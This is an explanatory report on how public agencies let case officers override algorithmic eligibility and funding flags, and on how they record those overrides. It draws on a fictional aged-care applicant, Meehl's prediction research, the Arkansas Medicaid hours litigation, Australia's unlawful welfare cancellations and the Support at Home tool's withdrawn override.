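# Human Override of Algorithmic Flags in Public-Service Eligibility Decisions: Recording Overrides and Their Reasons

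## Flags, case officers and overrides

Public agencies in many countries use algorithms to help decide who qualifies for a benefit or service, how much support a person gets and who comes first in the queue. In many of these programmes, a public employee handles the case and sees the algorithm's output before the agency acts on it. Sometimes the employee disagrees, and the agency's rules may allow a different decision. Agencies differ in whether they record what changed and why.

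A *flag* is any algorithmic output that marks a case for a particular treatment: a score, a classification, a priority rank or a recommended decision. A flag need not imply suspicion, so the term covers a recommendation of six hours of home care a week as well as a fraud alert. A *case officer* is the public employee or contractor who handles the case and sees the flag, such as an assessor, caseworker or call screener. An *override* is a decision by an authorised human that differs from what the flag recommends.

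### One application, from form to appeal

Margaret Doyle, a fictional applicant, is 81, lives alone and asks for help at home. Her agency, its levels of support and its rules are also fictional, but her case roughly follows the order that the Australian Department of Health's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) sets out for aged-care assessors.

A call handler takes Mrs Doyle's details by phone, and the software copies them into an assessment form. A case officer visits her and fills in the rest. One question is about getting to places beyond walking distance, and the possible answers are "without help", "with some help" and "completely unable". Mrs Doyle takes the bus on good days and stays at home on bad ones. The officer picks "with some help", though a colleague might have picked "completely unable". The officer ticks a box at the foot of each page to confirm that the information is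 correct. The form also has a field for carers, where the officer enters Mrs Doyle's daughter, who cooks for her and helps her bathe. The daughter mentions that she is moving abroad in five weeks, but the form has no field for that.

The recommendation appears only when the officer finalises the form. It is for Level 2, which is six hours a week. The screen has buttons to accept or override it. The programme's rules say that support must cover the applicant's needs over the coming year, and the officer thinks that without the daughter, Mrs Doyle will need Level 3, which is ten hours. The officer is busy and accepts Level 2. The delegate, a second official with the legal power to decide, approves it. The agency sends Mrs Doyle a notice with her level, hours and appeal deadline.

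She appeals after her daughter has left. In the file, the reviewer finds the answers, the recommendation, the officer's acceptance and the delegate's approval. The file does not show whether the officer considered the daughter's move and decided that it did not count, never thought about it, or thought Level 3 was right but had no time to argue for it.

### What a flag decides, and how it goes wrong

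Mrs Doyle's flag set an amount of support. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on algorithms in American public benefits, gives hours of home care and levels of income support as typical examples. Other flags concern eligibility, which is usually a yes or a no. A third group ranks people for something scarce, such as a place on a programme or an officer's time. Overriding an eligibility flag reverses the answer for one person. Overriding an amount can raise or lower it, by a little or a lot. Moving someone up a queue moves other people down, and they will probably never learn that an officer made the change.

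Agencies build the algorithms behind these flags in two main ways. In a rules-based system, programmers turn law or policy into fixed steps. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives the example of a tax credit, where hard thresholds on income and expenses determine who qualifies. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, which sorts older people into eight home-care funding classes, is also rules-based. Assessors may override it only in a few pre-defined circumstances, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. In a statistical system, developers use records of past cases to work out how often an outcome followed for people with similar data, then turn that rate into a score for the next person. A statistical version of Mrs Doyle's flag might estimate her chance of entering a nursing home within a year.

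A *wrong flag* recommends something other than what the law and the true facts of the case require. In a rules-based system, the cause may be a wrong answer on the form, a programmer's misreading of the law, or a rule that is sound for most people but doesn't account for a legally relevant fact, such as the daughter's departure. A misreading of the law recurs for every applicant with the same relevant answers, and a lawyer with access to the code can find it without waiting to see what happens to applicants.

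Statistical scores go wrong in different ways. Even a well-made score leads to the wrong treatment for some people, because people with identical data can have different outcomes. Developers may also have had too few useful facts or incomplete records. Recht notes that populations change faster than anyone updates the prediction rules, and that some medical risk assessments stay fixed for decades although they lose their value within years. The past outcome that developers chose to predict may also be a poor proxy for what the statute requires. One unexpected outcome does not show that a score was faulty. If a score gives Mrs Doyle a 30 per cent chance of entering a nursing home and she enters one, the score may still have been good.

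### Overrides and unrecorded discretion

An officer can override a flag only if the flag recommends something. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban distinguish three human roles: reviewing a finished output and keeping or changing it, using the output as one aid among several in reaching a decision, and supplying information while the algorithm makes the final determination. Overrides fit the first role most clearly. If the officer sees only a number, such as a risk of 7 out of 10, nobody can tell whether the decision departed from it unless the agency has said what a 7 should lead to.

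An officer can override a flag to be more generous, such as by lifting Mrs Doyle to Level 3, or less generous, such as by dropping her to Level 1. The *override rate*, the share of flags shown to officers that they overturn, counts both. An agency's rate of 10 per cent could therefore come from officers who give people more than a stingy rule allows or from officers who cut people off.

Officers often use judgement without overriding the algorithm. Mrs Doyle's officer used some in choosing "with some help", and more in accepting a level that seemed too low. The officer could also have reopened the form, deleted the daughter from the carer field and run the algorithm again. If the result was then Level 3, the officer could have accepted it, and the agency's statistics would have counted the case as agreement between human and algorithm. Changing the answers so that the algorithm produces the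 result the officer wants is called *input adjustment*.

All of these can be *unrecorded discretion*, which is human judgement that changed or could have changed an outcome but left no retrievable trace of who decided what and why. An override can also be unrecorded discretion if the software stores only the final level. So can an acceptance. An officer may accept a flag because it is right, or because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

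Researchers who study discretion without such a record have to infer it. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) used machine learning to study caseworkers' decisions in homeless services. The decisions were highly predictable overall, but simple rules captured only some of that predictability. The paper treated the decisions that the simple rules missed as discretionary, and found that these mostly concerned households that would count as less vulnerable. The method is ingenious, but the inference is loose, because a decision that no simple rule explains could reflect compassion, prejudice, a mistake, or a fact the caseworker knew but the dataset lacked. The pattern of decisions alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

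### The broken leg

The arguments for letting officers override a statistical prediction, and for keeping such overrides rare, both go back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl. His *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts' informal judgement with formulas built from past rates. In his best-known example, as Recht retells it, an actuarial table gives a Professor Glotz a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but a human who knows he has a broken leg this Friday will rightly put the chance near zero. Like the broken leg, the departure of Mrs Doyle's daughter is rare, decisive and absent from the algorithm's data.

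Meehl proposed checking how often experts are right when they sense that a case is special, and ignoring them if the table still does better. Experts had a poor record up to then. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess had scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors, such as whether a man had ever held a job, and added up the points. He compared the result with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. Among men forecast to keep their parole, Burgess's sum was right 86 per cent of the time and the psychiatrists 85 and 80 per cent. Among men forecast to break it, the sum was right 51 per cent of the time and the psychiatrists 30 and 51 per cent. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the sum gave a forecast for everyone.

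Later reviews had similar results. Grove and colleagues gathered 136 comparisons in 2000. Mechanical methods were better by about five percentage points or more in 46 per cent of them, the two were roughly level in 48 per cent, and human judgement was clearly better in under 6 per cent. Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 comparisons in 2006 and found that statistical methods did better in 52 per cent, the two were level in 38 per cent, and clinicians did better in 10 per cent. Extra information did not reliably help the experts. In several of the studies that existed by 1954, they had all the information the formula used and more, but were no more accurate than the formula.

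Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition from the way researchers score predictions. Under a measure known as the Brier score, the penalty for each prediction is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted chance of an event and *y* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If 30 of 100 applicants with identical forms enter a nursing home within a year, the single prediction with the lowest average penalty is the group's own rate, 0.30, which gives a penalty of 0.21. An officer who varies the prediction between applicants without further information will on average do worse.

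Suppose the broken leg is the imminent loss of a carer, which affects five of the 100 people, and four of those five enter a home. An officer who knows this can predict 0.80 for the five and about 0.27 for the other 95. The prediction changes greatly for the five, but the average penalty falls only from 0.21 to roughly 0.20. Recht makes a related objection to judging decisions only by averages, because people care about the decisions that affect them and officials often weigh benefits that the average leaves out.

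The arithmetic also shows why overrides of a good algorithm should be rare. If 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no flags are right, an officer who overrides 50 and is right about 30 of those removes 30 errors and adds 20, a net reduction of ten. An officer who is right about only 20 adds more errors than they remove. No officer who makes more than 200 overrides can reduce the total number of errors, because there are only 100 to correct. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If refusing care to someone who needs it is much worse than granting it to someone who could manage without it, overrides that grant care can be worth making even when officers are right less than half the time.

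Meehl's finding covers only predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, made from data a machine can read. Many public-benefit eligibility decisions involve no prediction. An officer who notices that the form has the wrong date of birth is correcting a fact, and seventy years of research comparing clinicians with formulas has little bearing on whether that correction should override the flag.

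### Why discretion stays at the front line

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) studied schools, police forces, welfare departments and lower courts, where workers deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. He argued that their decisions, and the routines they invent to manage their work, effectively become the agency's policy. Legislators and senior managers set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but what a person receives still depends on the worker handling the case.

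He gave three reasons why no agency can remove this discretion altogether. First, some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format. Second, some tasks require workers to observe people sensitively, because the public wants agencies to show compassion in special circumstances as well as impartiality. Third, discretion helps to legitimize the welfare state, because it supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that workers can help them. The third reason is about appearances as much as good decisions, and gives reformers less cause to protect discretion than the other two.

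More rules do not necessarily mean less discretion. Lipsky described welfare regulations as encyclopedic and constantly changing, so workers could consistently apply only the most basic ones and had to choose among the rest. An algorithm removes some of that choice because software can apply a thousand rules to every case, but the officer still has to decide what a phrase like "with some help" means. Whether managers and computers have since removed discretion from social work is a long-running dispute. Evans and Harris argue in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion* that the loss has been exaggerated.

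Discretion also has risks. Lipsky wrote that workers with too many cases and too little time take shortcuts, and that at worst they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. He saw reformers restrict discretion, then restore it, then restrict it again. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, places algorithms in this history. Agencies adopt them to make decisions more accurate and consistent. They then face the objection that a fixed procedure cannot respond to individual circumstances, so they bring back a human to review the output. The override button on the officer's screen is a result of this compromise, but Green doubts that people can do what such policies expect of them.

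Suppose Mrs Doyle's officer had overridden the flag and given her Level 3. Someone who followed Meehl would want to know how often this officer's overrides turn out well, compared with the flags they replaced. Someone who followed Lipsky would want to know whether the officer was responding to her circumstances or simply liked her. Neither could tell from a file that recorded only "Level 3". To judge whether the override was right, they would need the recommendation and the answers it was based on, what the officer knew about the daughter, and what the programme's rules allowed. They would also need a way to find similar applicants whose officers did not override the flag.

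## How override paths are designed and who may use them

An *override path* is the set of rules and software steps by which someone can make, approve and record an override. It begins with the law that determines who may make the decision. In Mrs Doyle's case, her officer could press an override button, but only the delegate could award her ten hours a week.

### Who holds the decision

A statute usually gives a power to a minister or the head of an agency, who cannot personally decide every claim. The minister or head therefore *delegates* by signing a document that lets people in certain posts use certain powers. An officer whose post is not listed in the document can collect facts, give advice and disagree with the algorithm, but cannot lawfully override its result, even if the software allows it.

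Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which attaches conditions to unemployment payments, divides its powers among three bodies. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), external employment-service providers may decide whether a job seeker had a valid reason for missing an appointment, record a demerit and suspend a payment. Only Services Australia, the government's payments agency, may reduce or cancel the payment as a penalty. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) oversees both. A provider's employee who knows that a job seeker was ill can decline to record a demerit but cannot reverse a cancellation.

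Under Australian social-security law, DEWR's Secretary may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law treats as the Secretary's own. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes official guidance that the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and that agencies should take independent legal advice before automating one.

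Some statutes say that an agency *must* pay a claimant who meets the conditions, so an officer who refuses out of suspicion breaks the law. Others say that the agency *may* act. In Britain, Australia and other common-law countries, an agency with this kind of power may have a policy, but it must not *fetter* its discretion, which means binding itself to a rule that leaves none. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords allowed the Board of Trade to refuse grants for items costing less than £25, as long as it would listen to an applicant with something new to say.

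An algorithm that recommends a result is much like such a policy. Where the law uses "may", an agency can use the recommendation as a starting point if the person deciding is really free to depart from it. If the software turns every recommendation into a decision, nobody can consider an argument for a different result. Where the law uses "must", the agency has no discretion to fetter, and officers need a way to correct factual errors and faulty code more than they need room for judgement.

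### From a free hand to none

Under a *free override*, the officer may replace the recommendation with any lawful result for any relevant reason. Arizona's Medicaid home-care tool, which suggests times for household and personal tasks, offers case managers some of this freedom. AHCCCS, the state's Medicaid agency, lets them allow more than the suggested time if they explain why in a comments section. Without a requirement like that, simple software might overwrite the old figure with the new one and keep no other record. A free override lets officers correct any wrong flag they notice, including one caused by a fact that no designer foresaw, but it also lets their own mistakes and prejudices affect the result.

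Many agencies allow overrides only on *listed grounds*. The officer picks a ground from a menu, and the software usually stores the choice but not the facts behind it. Some lists are much broader than others. The California Department of Social Services set a guideline of up to one hour a week for food shopping, "unless the recipient's needs require an exception", which covers almost anything. The few pre-defined circumstances in Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool cover far less. Suppose Mrs Doyle's agency listed a recent hospital stay and a terminal illness, but not the loss of a carer. Her officer would have to accept Level 2 or stretch one of the grounds to fit. A narrow list leaves uncorrected the broken-leg errors that are the best argument for overrides, and it encourages officers to record grounds that aren't true.

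A path can also allow changes in only one direction, for example by letting officers raise an award but not lower it. Idaho's rule on increases shows that a power to raise awards may be of little use. In 2011 the state adopted a tool that calculated personal budgets for disabled people's care. According to Brown, Richardson and colleagues in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, a budget could go up only if programme managers found that the person needed more for "health and safety", which nobody had defined. The result was large cuts and long appeals. The judge in a class action by more than 4,000 people found that the developers had used a small, unrepresentative dataset and that the state had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs. An upward-only path leaves excessive awards in place and corrects low ones only when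 the permitted grounds for an increase are met. If the software stores only the final budget, the record does not show whether a manager refused an increase or never considered one.

With *supervisor approval*, the officer proposes a different result and a supervisor accepts or rejects it. The software has to store each request to route it, but may not keep the ones supervisors reject. In the earlier example, an officer's 50 overrides cut the errors among 1,000 flags from 100 to 90. If a supervisor blocked 15 of the 20 bad overrides and, by mistake, five of the 30 good ones, the errors would fall to 80. But 70 of those 80 would be wrong flags that the officer accepted and the supervisor never saw. Approval also takes time, so an officer as busy as Mrs Doyle's may accept a doubtful flag to avoid asking.

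With *escalation to a central team*, the officer refers the case to specialists who make the decision. The referral usually records the date, the sender and some account of the problem. A team that receives the same complaint from forty officers can also work out that a rule is at fault. However, specialists who have never met Mrs Doyle will know about her daughter only if someone wrote it down, and any wrong flag that the officer doesn't refer remains in place.

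Some systems let officers *correct inputs but not the result*. An officer can fix a wrong date of birth and run the algorithm again. The software may keep both versions of the form or overwrite the first, and even a full history shows only that an answer changed, not whether the new one is more accurate. This path can fix factual mistakes but not a misread statute, an outdated score or a missing field, and an officer who wants to get around one of those problems has an obvious reason to adjust the inputs.

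Finally, a system may have *no override*. The officer passes on the result, and any log holds only the algorithm's output. Every wrong flag stands until the person affected appeals or someone repairs the system. This may do little harm for a simple age threshold, provided that someone can correct a wrong age, but it is a poor design for deciding how much help an 81-year-old needs with bathing.

### Policy and discretionary overrides

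Child-protection and correctional agencies often distinguish overrides by who made the judgement behind them. Many American child-protection agencies use a set of assessment tools called Structured Decision Making, in which a caseworker scores a family on a list of factors and the total gives a risk level from low to very high. Under a *policy override*, a rule requires the highest level in named circumstances, such as a severe non-accidental injury to a child, whatever the score. The caseworker may also make a *discretionary override*, based on professional judgement about the particular family. Agencies typically limit this to one level and ask a supervisor to approve it.

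American federal probation officers use a similar distinction. Their policy overrides cover categories such as people with convictions for sex offences, who may score low on a tool that predicts reoffending in general. The agency supervises them more closely because it fears a rare but very harmful outcome. An accurate score may therefore be a poor guide to how much supervision the agency wants.

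A policy override is therefore more like an extra rule in the algorithm than a disagreement with it. If the software applied the rule itself, the higher level would be part of the flag. To check a policy override, a reviewer asks whether the named fact was present, and also looks for cases where the officer missed it. A discretionary override is harder to check because the reviewer must judge whether the officer's reasons justified departing from the flag.

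An override rate that combines policy and discretionary overrides can mislead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 families meet a policy rule that changes their level, and caseworkers make discretionary overrides for another 20. The rate is 12 per cent, but caseworkers used their own judgement against the score in only 2 per cent of cases. If the agency adds a policy rule, the rate will rise even if caseworkers think no differently of the tool.

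### Arkansas takes the hours from its nurses

In Arkansas, Medicaid pays for carers who help disabled people eat, dress and move about at home. Until 2016 a state nurse set the weekly hours. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, nurses at first asked about 30 questions, then from 2013 used an electronic assessment with more than 280. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services merged two programmes into one, called ARChoices, and introduced an algorithm known as Resource Utilization Groups. Nurses still asked the questions, but the algorithm sorted each person into one of 23 groups. The group determined the hours, so a nurse could influence them only through the answers.

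Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. Brown and colleagues report that the new system gave him 32, though his condition had not changed. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that most recipients could now get fewer than 40 hours unless they met special criteria, such as relying on a breathing machine. The plaintiffs in a later federal case, *Elder v. Putnam*, alleged that about half of all recipients lost services. These figures don't establish whether the earlier or the new hours were right, because some nurses may have been too generous and different nurses may have treated similar people differently.

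Seven recipients sued in January 2017, arguing that the state had not given the public enough detail about the algorithm when it made the rule. They alleged an average cut of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The harms listed in Midpage's (2017) case summary include going without food, staying in soiled clothing and missing treatment. In February a judge barred the state from reassessing the plaintiffs and cutting their hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the order that November. In May 2018 the judge ruled that the notice had been inadequate and barred the state from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it had adopted the rule properly.

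Legal Aid thought the state could let nurses set the hours again. George Failla, a federal Medicaid official, wrote in June 2018 that it could not. The federal government had approved the programme with a particular assessment method, and Failla said it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer and later a co-author of *Rethinking the Loop*, replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm, and that Arkansas had combined an electronic assessment with nurses' discretion before 2016. The dispute was more about authority than the quality of nurses' judgement. The federal government normally paid about 70 per cent of the cost, and state officials feared losing the money if they broke the programme's terms. Meanwhile, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 people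 were due for their annual assessment.

The state tried to bring the algorithm back through an emergency rule, but the judge suspended the rule and found the department in contempt. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a panel of legislators later backed rules for the algorithm, although one legislator called it "not the system we want". In January 2019 the state replaced the algorithm with another tool. A nurse from the contractor Optum asked the questions, an algorithm placed the applicant in an eligibility tier, and the department allocated services through a care plan.

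A second lawsuit accused individual officials of violating recipients' right to due process. The officials failed to get it dismissed and lost again on appeal in Justia's *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022). The state then settled for almost $500,000, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. It agreed to fix the appeals process, give people better notice of the reasons for cuts and track key statistics. The litigation did not end the use of algorithms or the limits on nurses. The first group of plaintiffs won because the state had given poor notice of its rule, and a state can fix that by giving better notice of the same rule.

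### Australia's automatic cancellations

Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers get a demerit when they miss an obligation, such as an appointment, without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. Those it finds capable enter the Penalty Zone, where they lose one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. The third leads to cancellation, after which the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

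Until April 2022, the law required the Secretary to impose the penalty if a person had persistently failed to meet obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the law's "must" to "may". Officers now had to decide whether the person had an excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was the right response. Cancellation might not be right for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

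The software still cancelled the payment immediately when an officer recorded a third failure without an excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in August 2025 that officers had not considered the new question either, and that the cancellations were unlawful. The system had constrained officers from using their new discretion and had led them not to make the decision at all. An officer who found no excuse but thought cancellation too harsh could have stopped it only by recording an excuse they did not believe in, which would have been input adjustment.

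Nobody at DEWR seems to have chosen this outcome. The department told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so it had not planned to change its processes. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the amendment, which they said was "never designed to support automation of decisions". Quality checks at both agencies missed the problem. A file with a failure, a finding of no excuse and a cancellation would have looked complete to anyone working from the old rule.

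The agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before the Secretary paused cancellations in July 2024. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the employment service. These figures cannot show how much smaller the gap would have been if officers had used their discretion, because no officer had used it.

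The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second investigation, published in December 2025, examined the human decisions that came before the cancellations. From April 2022 to July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures providers had reported for people in the Penalty Zone, and overturned 27 per cent of the providers' decisions after talking to the job seeker. In a separate set of 3,820 capability assessments, it found 51 per cent of people incapable of meeting the plans their providers had settled, mainly because of information the job seeker had not previously disclosed. These reviews corrected decisions made by people rather than by an algorithm, but the results are also relevant to central review. Services Australia caught many errors, but the providers' notes that the Ombudsman saw were minimal and generic, so the result in those cases depended most on whether job seekers could explain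 their circumstances to a stranger.

The missing decisions also made it hard to compensate people. DEWR chose to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion lawfully. Its reviewers therefore had to work out what an officer acting lawfully would have decided, in some cases more than three years later, and people who disagreed had to find old information to support their claims. The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445.

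In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR said it accepted the recommendations that applied to it. The Point (2026) reported that the government also announced A$44 million to repair the framework, much of it for human decision-makers. In an August 2026 statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan promised human involvement in key parts of the process and discretion where the law requires it. Cancellations for persistent failures were to stay paused until early 2027.

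DEWR restarted two other parts of the framework on 26 October 2026: suspensions for refusing work, and cancellations for not reconnecting with employment services within four weeks when required to. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, objected that DEWR had not shown how its new processes would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions. It said the returning rules had led to more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year before the pause.

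## An Australian home-care system that withdrew the override

The software for Support at Home, the Australian programme that pays for older people's care in their own homes, still has an override button, but since 1 November 2025 the rules have stopped officers from using it to change how much ongoing help a person gets. This is almost the reverse of the Targeted Compliance Framework, where Parliament gave officers a discretion that the software did not take into account.

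### From answers to a funding level

The case officer in this programme is an assessor, who interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital form about physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. The IAT contains 11 standard, clinically validated tests of things such as memory or mobility, and the assessor uses each one only when the applicant's situation calls for it.

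An algorithm then processes the answers in three layers, according to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law. It first assesses functional ability, meaning what the person can and cannot do. It then considers how well existing help meets the person's needs. Mrs Doyle's daughter would matter here, because the needs she meets today will remain after she moves abroad. Finally, the algorithm adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and help. The result is a Support at Home level, a place in the more basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or a finding that the person doesn't qualify for ongoing home support.

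The national audit office, ANAO, in *Aged care single assessment system*, calls the algorithm rules-based. That fits the layers for functional ability and existing help, whose criteria anyone can read in the Aged Care Rules 2025. The compounding factors work differently. A departmental official explained in an email of October 2025 that this layer consists of regression equations, which the Rules do not set out. A regression equation gives each factor a weight estimated from data and adds the results:

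score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a fact about the person and each *w* is its weight. A lawyer with a copy of the Rules could check part of Mrs Doyle's result by hand, but would need the weights to check the rest.

The algorithm's accuracy also depends on what the developers fitted it to. The best method, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, is to assess many people, see what care they need and then find out whether the services they receive lead to good outcomes. The article found no public evidence that anyone had done this for the IAT. Instead, experts had read assessment answers and estimated how much support each person would need. An algorithm built this way can closely reproduce expert opinion without anyone knowing whether that opinion was right. Researchers had checked the formulas in Meehl's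 tradition against what later happened to people, so their success is no evidence that the IAT is accurate.

Support at Home has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 a year at Level 1 to A$78,106 at Level 8. Adjacent levels differ by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. A person placed at Level 1 instead of Level 2 receives about a third less.

A separate algorithm puts each Support at Home applicant in a priority category, which affects how soon the funding arrives. An error in this queueing flag can leave someone who was approved for the right level of help waiting a long time to receive it. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for the level of help they had been approved for, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of a report by the broadcaster ABC.

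### What changed on 1 November 2025

The new Aged Care Act and Support at Home started on 1 November 2025. Just before the change, departmental officials called the organisations that employ assessors. Their talking points, among the released documents, covered a new edition of the assessment manual that "clarified" when an assessor could override the IAT.

If an assessor plans to recommend ongoing home support, the assessor must accept the level that the IAT produces. An email about the manual gave the example of moving someone from Level 3 to Level 4 as a use of the override function that assessors should avoid. The permitted overrides are for recommending something else:

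- a short-term pathway, such as restorative care, end-of-life care or the Transition Care Programme;
- residential care, either permanent or for respite, when the assessor is not also recommending ongoing home support.

Every ground listed for this path moves the person to a different kind of service. The IAT therefore has no override for someone like Mrs Doyle, who needs ongoing help at home and disagrees only about how much.

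In answers prepared for questions it expected, the department said that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people but should consider using the culturally appropriate tests in the IAT. For cases where the assessor or the delegate thought the level was wrong, it described how the algorithm worked and said the client could ask for a review within 28 days of receiving the decision. A delegate who found an error in an assessment could request a correction within 42 days of the decision. An assessor who had entered every answer correctly and still thought the level was too low had no error to correct and no right to ask for a review.

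The department's legal argument was that delegates have no choice to make. Delegates decide a person's level under section 78 of the Act, but they must follow the criteria in the Rules, and the department read section 81-10 of the Rules as allowing no ongoing level other than the IAT's. On this reading, the algorithm determines the outcome of every decision a human legally makes, and the rule against fettering does not help an applicant.

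The override button remained because assessors still needed it for the permitted pathways, but they had to enter a reason each time they used it. From 1 November, the department planned to monitor overrides. If one departed from the guidance, the department would raise it with the assessor's employer as part of managing the employer's contract. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. Employers had a financial reason to respond, since the contracts were worth A$1.5 billion over five years.

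If an assessor under that arrangement changes Level 2 to Level 3 and writes that the applicant's daughter is about to leave, the entry is evidence both that the flag may be wrong and that the assessor broke the rules. The entry goes to the body that pays the assessor's employer. Most assessors will presumably stop writing such entries. If the number of overrides then falls, that will not show that assessors have come to agree with the algorithm, because the rules require them to accept its result whatever they think.

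Assessors still use judgement in the process. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that independent senator David Pocock asked officials what the assessors were for if they could not override the result. According to the department's talking points, assessors use clinical judgement in completing the IAT. Their discretion therefore applies to the answers they enter instead of the level assigned, which makes it harder to see and encourages them to adjust the answers to change the result.

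### When the power went, and why

In April 2023 the department began a three-month trial of the IAT, which produced 22,002 assessments. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to decide whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. The department had not yet settled how far a human would keep the final decision over funding, so Taylor Fry looked mainly at whether the data suited a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. Taylor Fry treated the possibility of a human making the final decision as an important limit on its opinion, and did not review whether the system could work without one.

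According to The Medical Republic, the Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget and covered both funding levels and priority categories. The removal took effect with the new Act.

Assessors seem to have learned of the decision to withdraw the override long after it was made. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, wrote that they had been told they would be able to exercise clinical judgement over the algorithm's results, and that this power was removed without consultation or announcement. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the IAT, called the outcome a betrayal of the group's intentions. The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* claims that released emails show that the department warned the aged-care minister, Sam Rae,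 three days before the launch that assessors would be unable to override the algorithm. If so, the warning came more than a year after the decision.

The department's stated reasons were consistency, equity and clear legal guidance. The link with the budget makes it plausible that the department also wanted to control costs. Raising awards increases spending, so a government that wants to predict its spending has reason to limit the power to raise them. But governments announce most large programmes through budgets, so the timing alone proves little.

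The released documents do not give an override rate from before November 2025, which would show how much the change mattered. Removing the power would have affected few people if assessors had been changing one level in a hundred, but a large part of the programme if they had been changing one in five. Whether applicants gained or lost would depend on whether assessors had mostly been lowering or raising levels. The department could still calculate the rate if the earlier software kept both the recommended and the final level.

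### What the review figures can show

By early June 2026, applicants had made 989 requests for review since the new system began. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page from the Coalition opposition, compares this with 170 requests in 2024–25. It describes the newer period as five months, but November to early June is about seven. Based on seven months, requests rose from about 14 a month to about 141.

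Review requests could have risen even if assessments did not get worse. Newspapers and politicians were telling people that the algorithm was unfair, which probably encouraged some to complain. The new rules also removed the easiest remedy, an override by the assessor before the decision, and left applicants to ask for a review afterwards. Some of the extra requests may be the kind of disagreement that assessors used to settle with an override.

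The department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. Aged Care Guide gives four outcomes.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed, so the decision stood | 92 | 15% |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not in any of these categories | 65 | 11% |

The four published categories add up to 541, and the last row is the difference between that and the total. Of the 224 requests that ended with a decision affirmed or changed, reviewers changed 59 per cent. Opponents of the algorithm could fairly cite that as a sign of trouble, but it does not show that the IAT gets 59 per cent of levels wrong, or even 22 per cent.

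People who think their level is too low are much more likely to ask for a review. Suppose the IAT classifies 100,000 people and gives 2,000 of them too little. If 120 of those people ask for a review, along with 80 whose level was right, and reviewers judge every case correctly, they will change 60 per cent of the decisions they review. Now suppose the IAT gives 20,000 people too little, but the same numbers ask for a review. The reviewers will again change 60 per cent, even though the tool gives ten times as many people too little. People who got too much will rarely ask for a review, so reviews also miss most errors in the applicant's favour.

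A changed decision also does not always mean that the algorithm failed, since the assessor may have entered a wrong answer or the applicant may have produced new medical evidence. Affirmed decisions are not clear evidence that it worked, either. If reviewers must apply the same criteria as the delegate, they may have to confirm a level that follows from the Rules even when they think it gives the person too little care. The 215 withdrawals could include people who received a new assessment, people who gave up and people who died.

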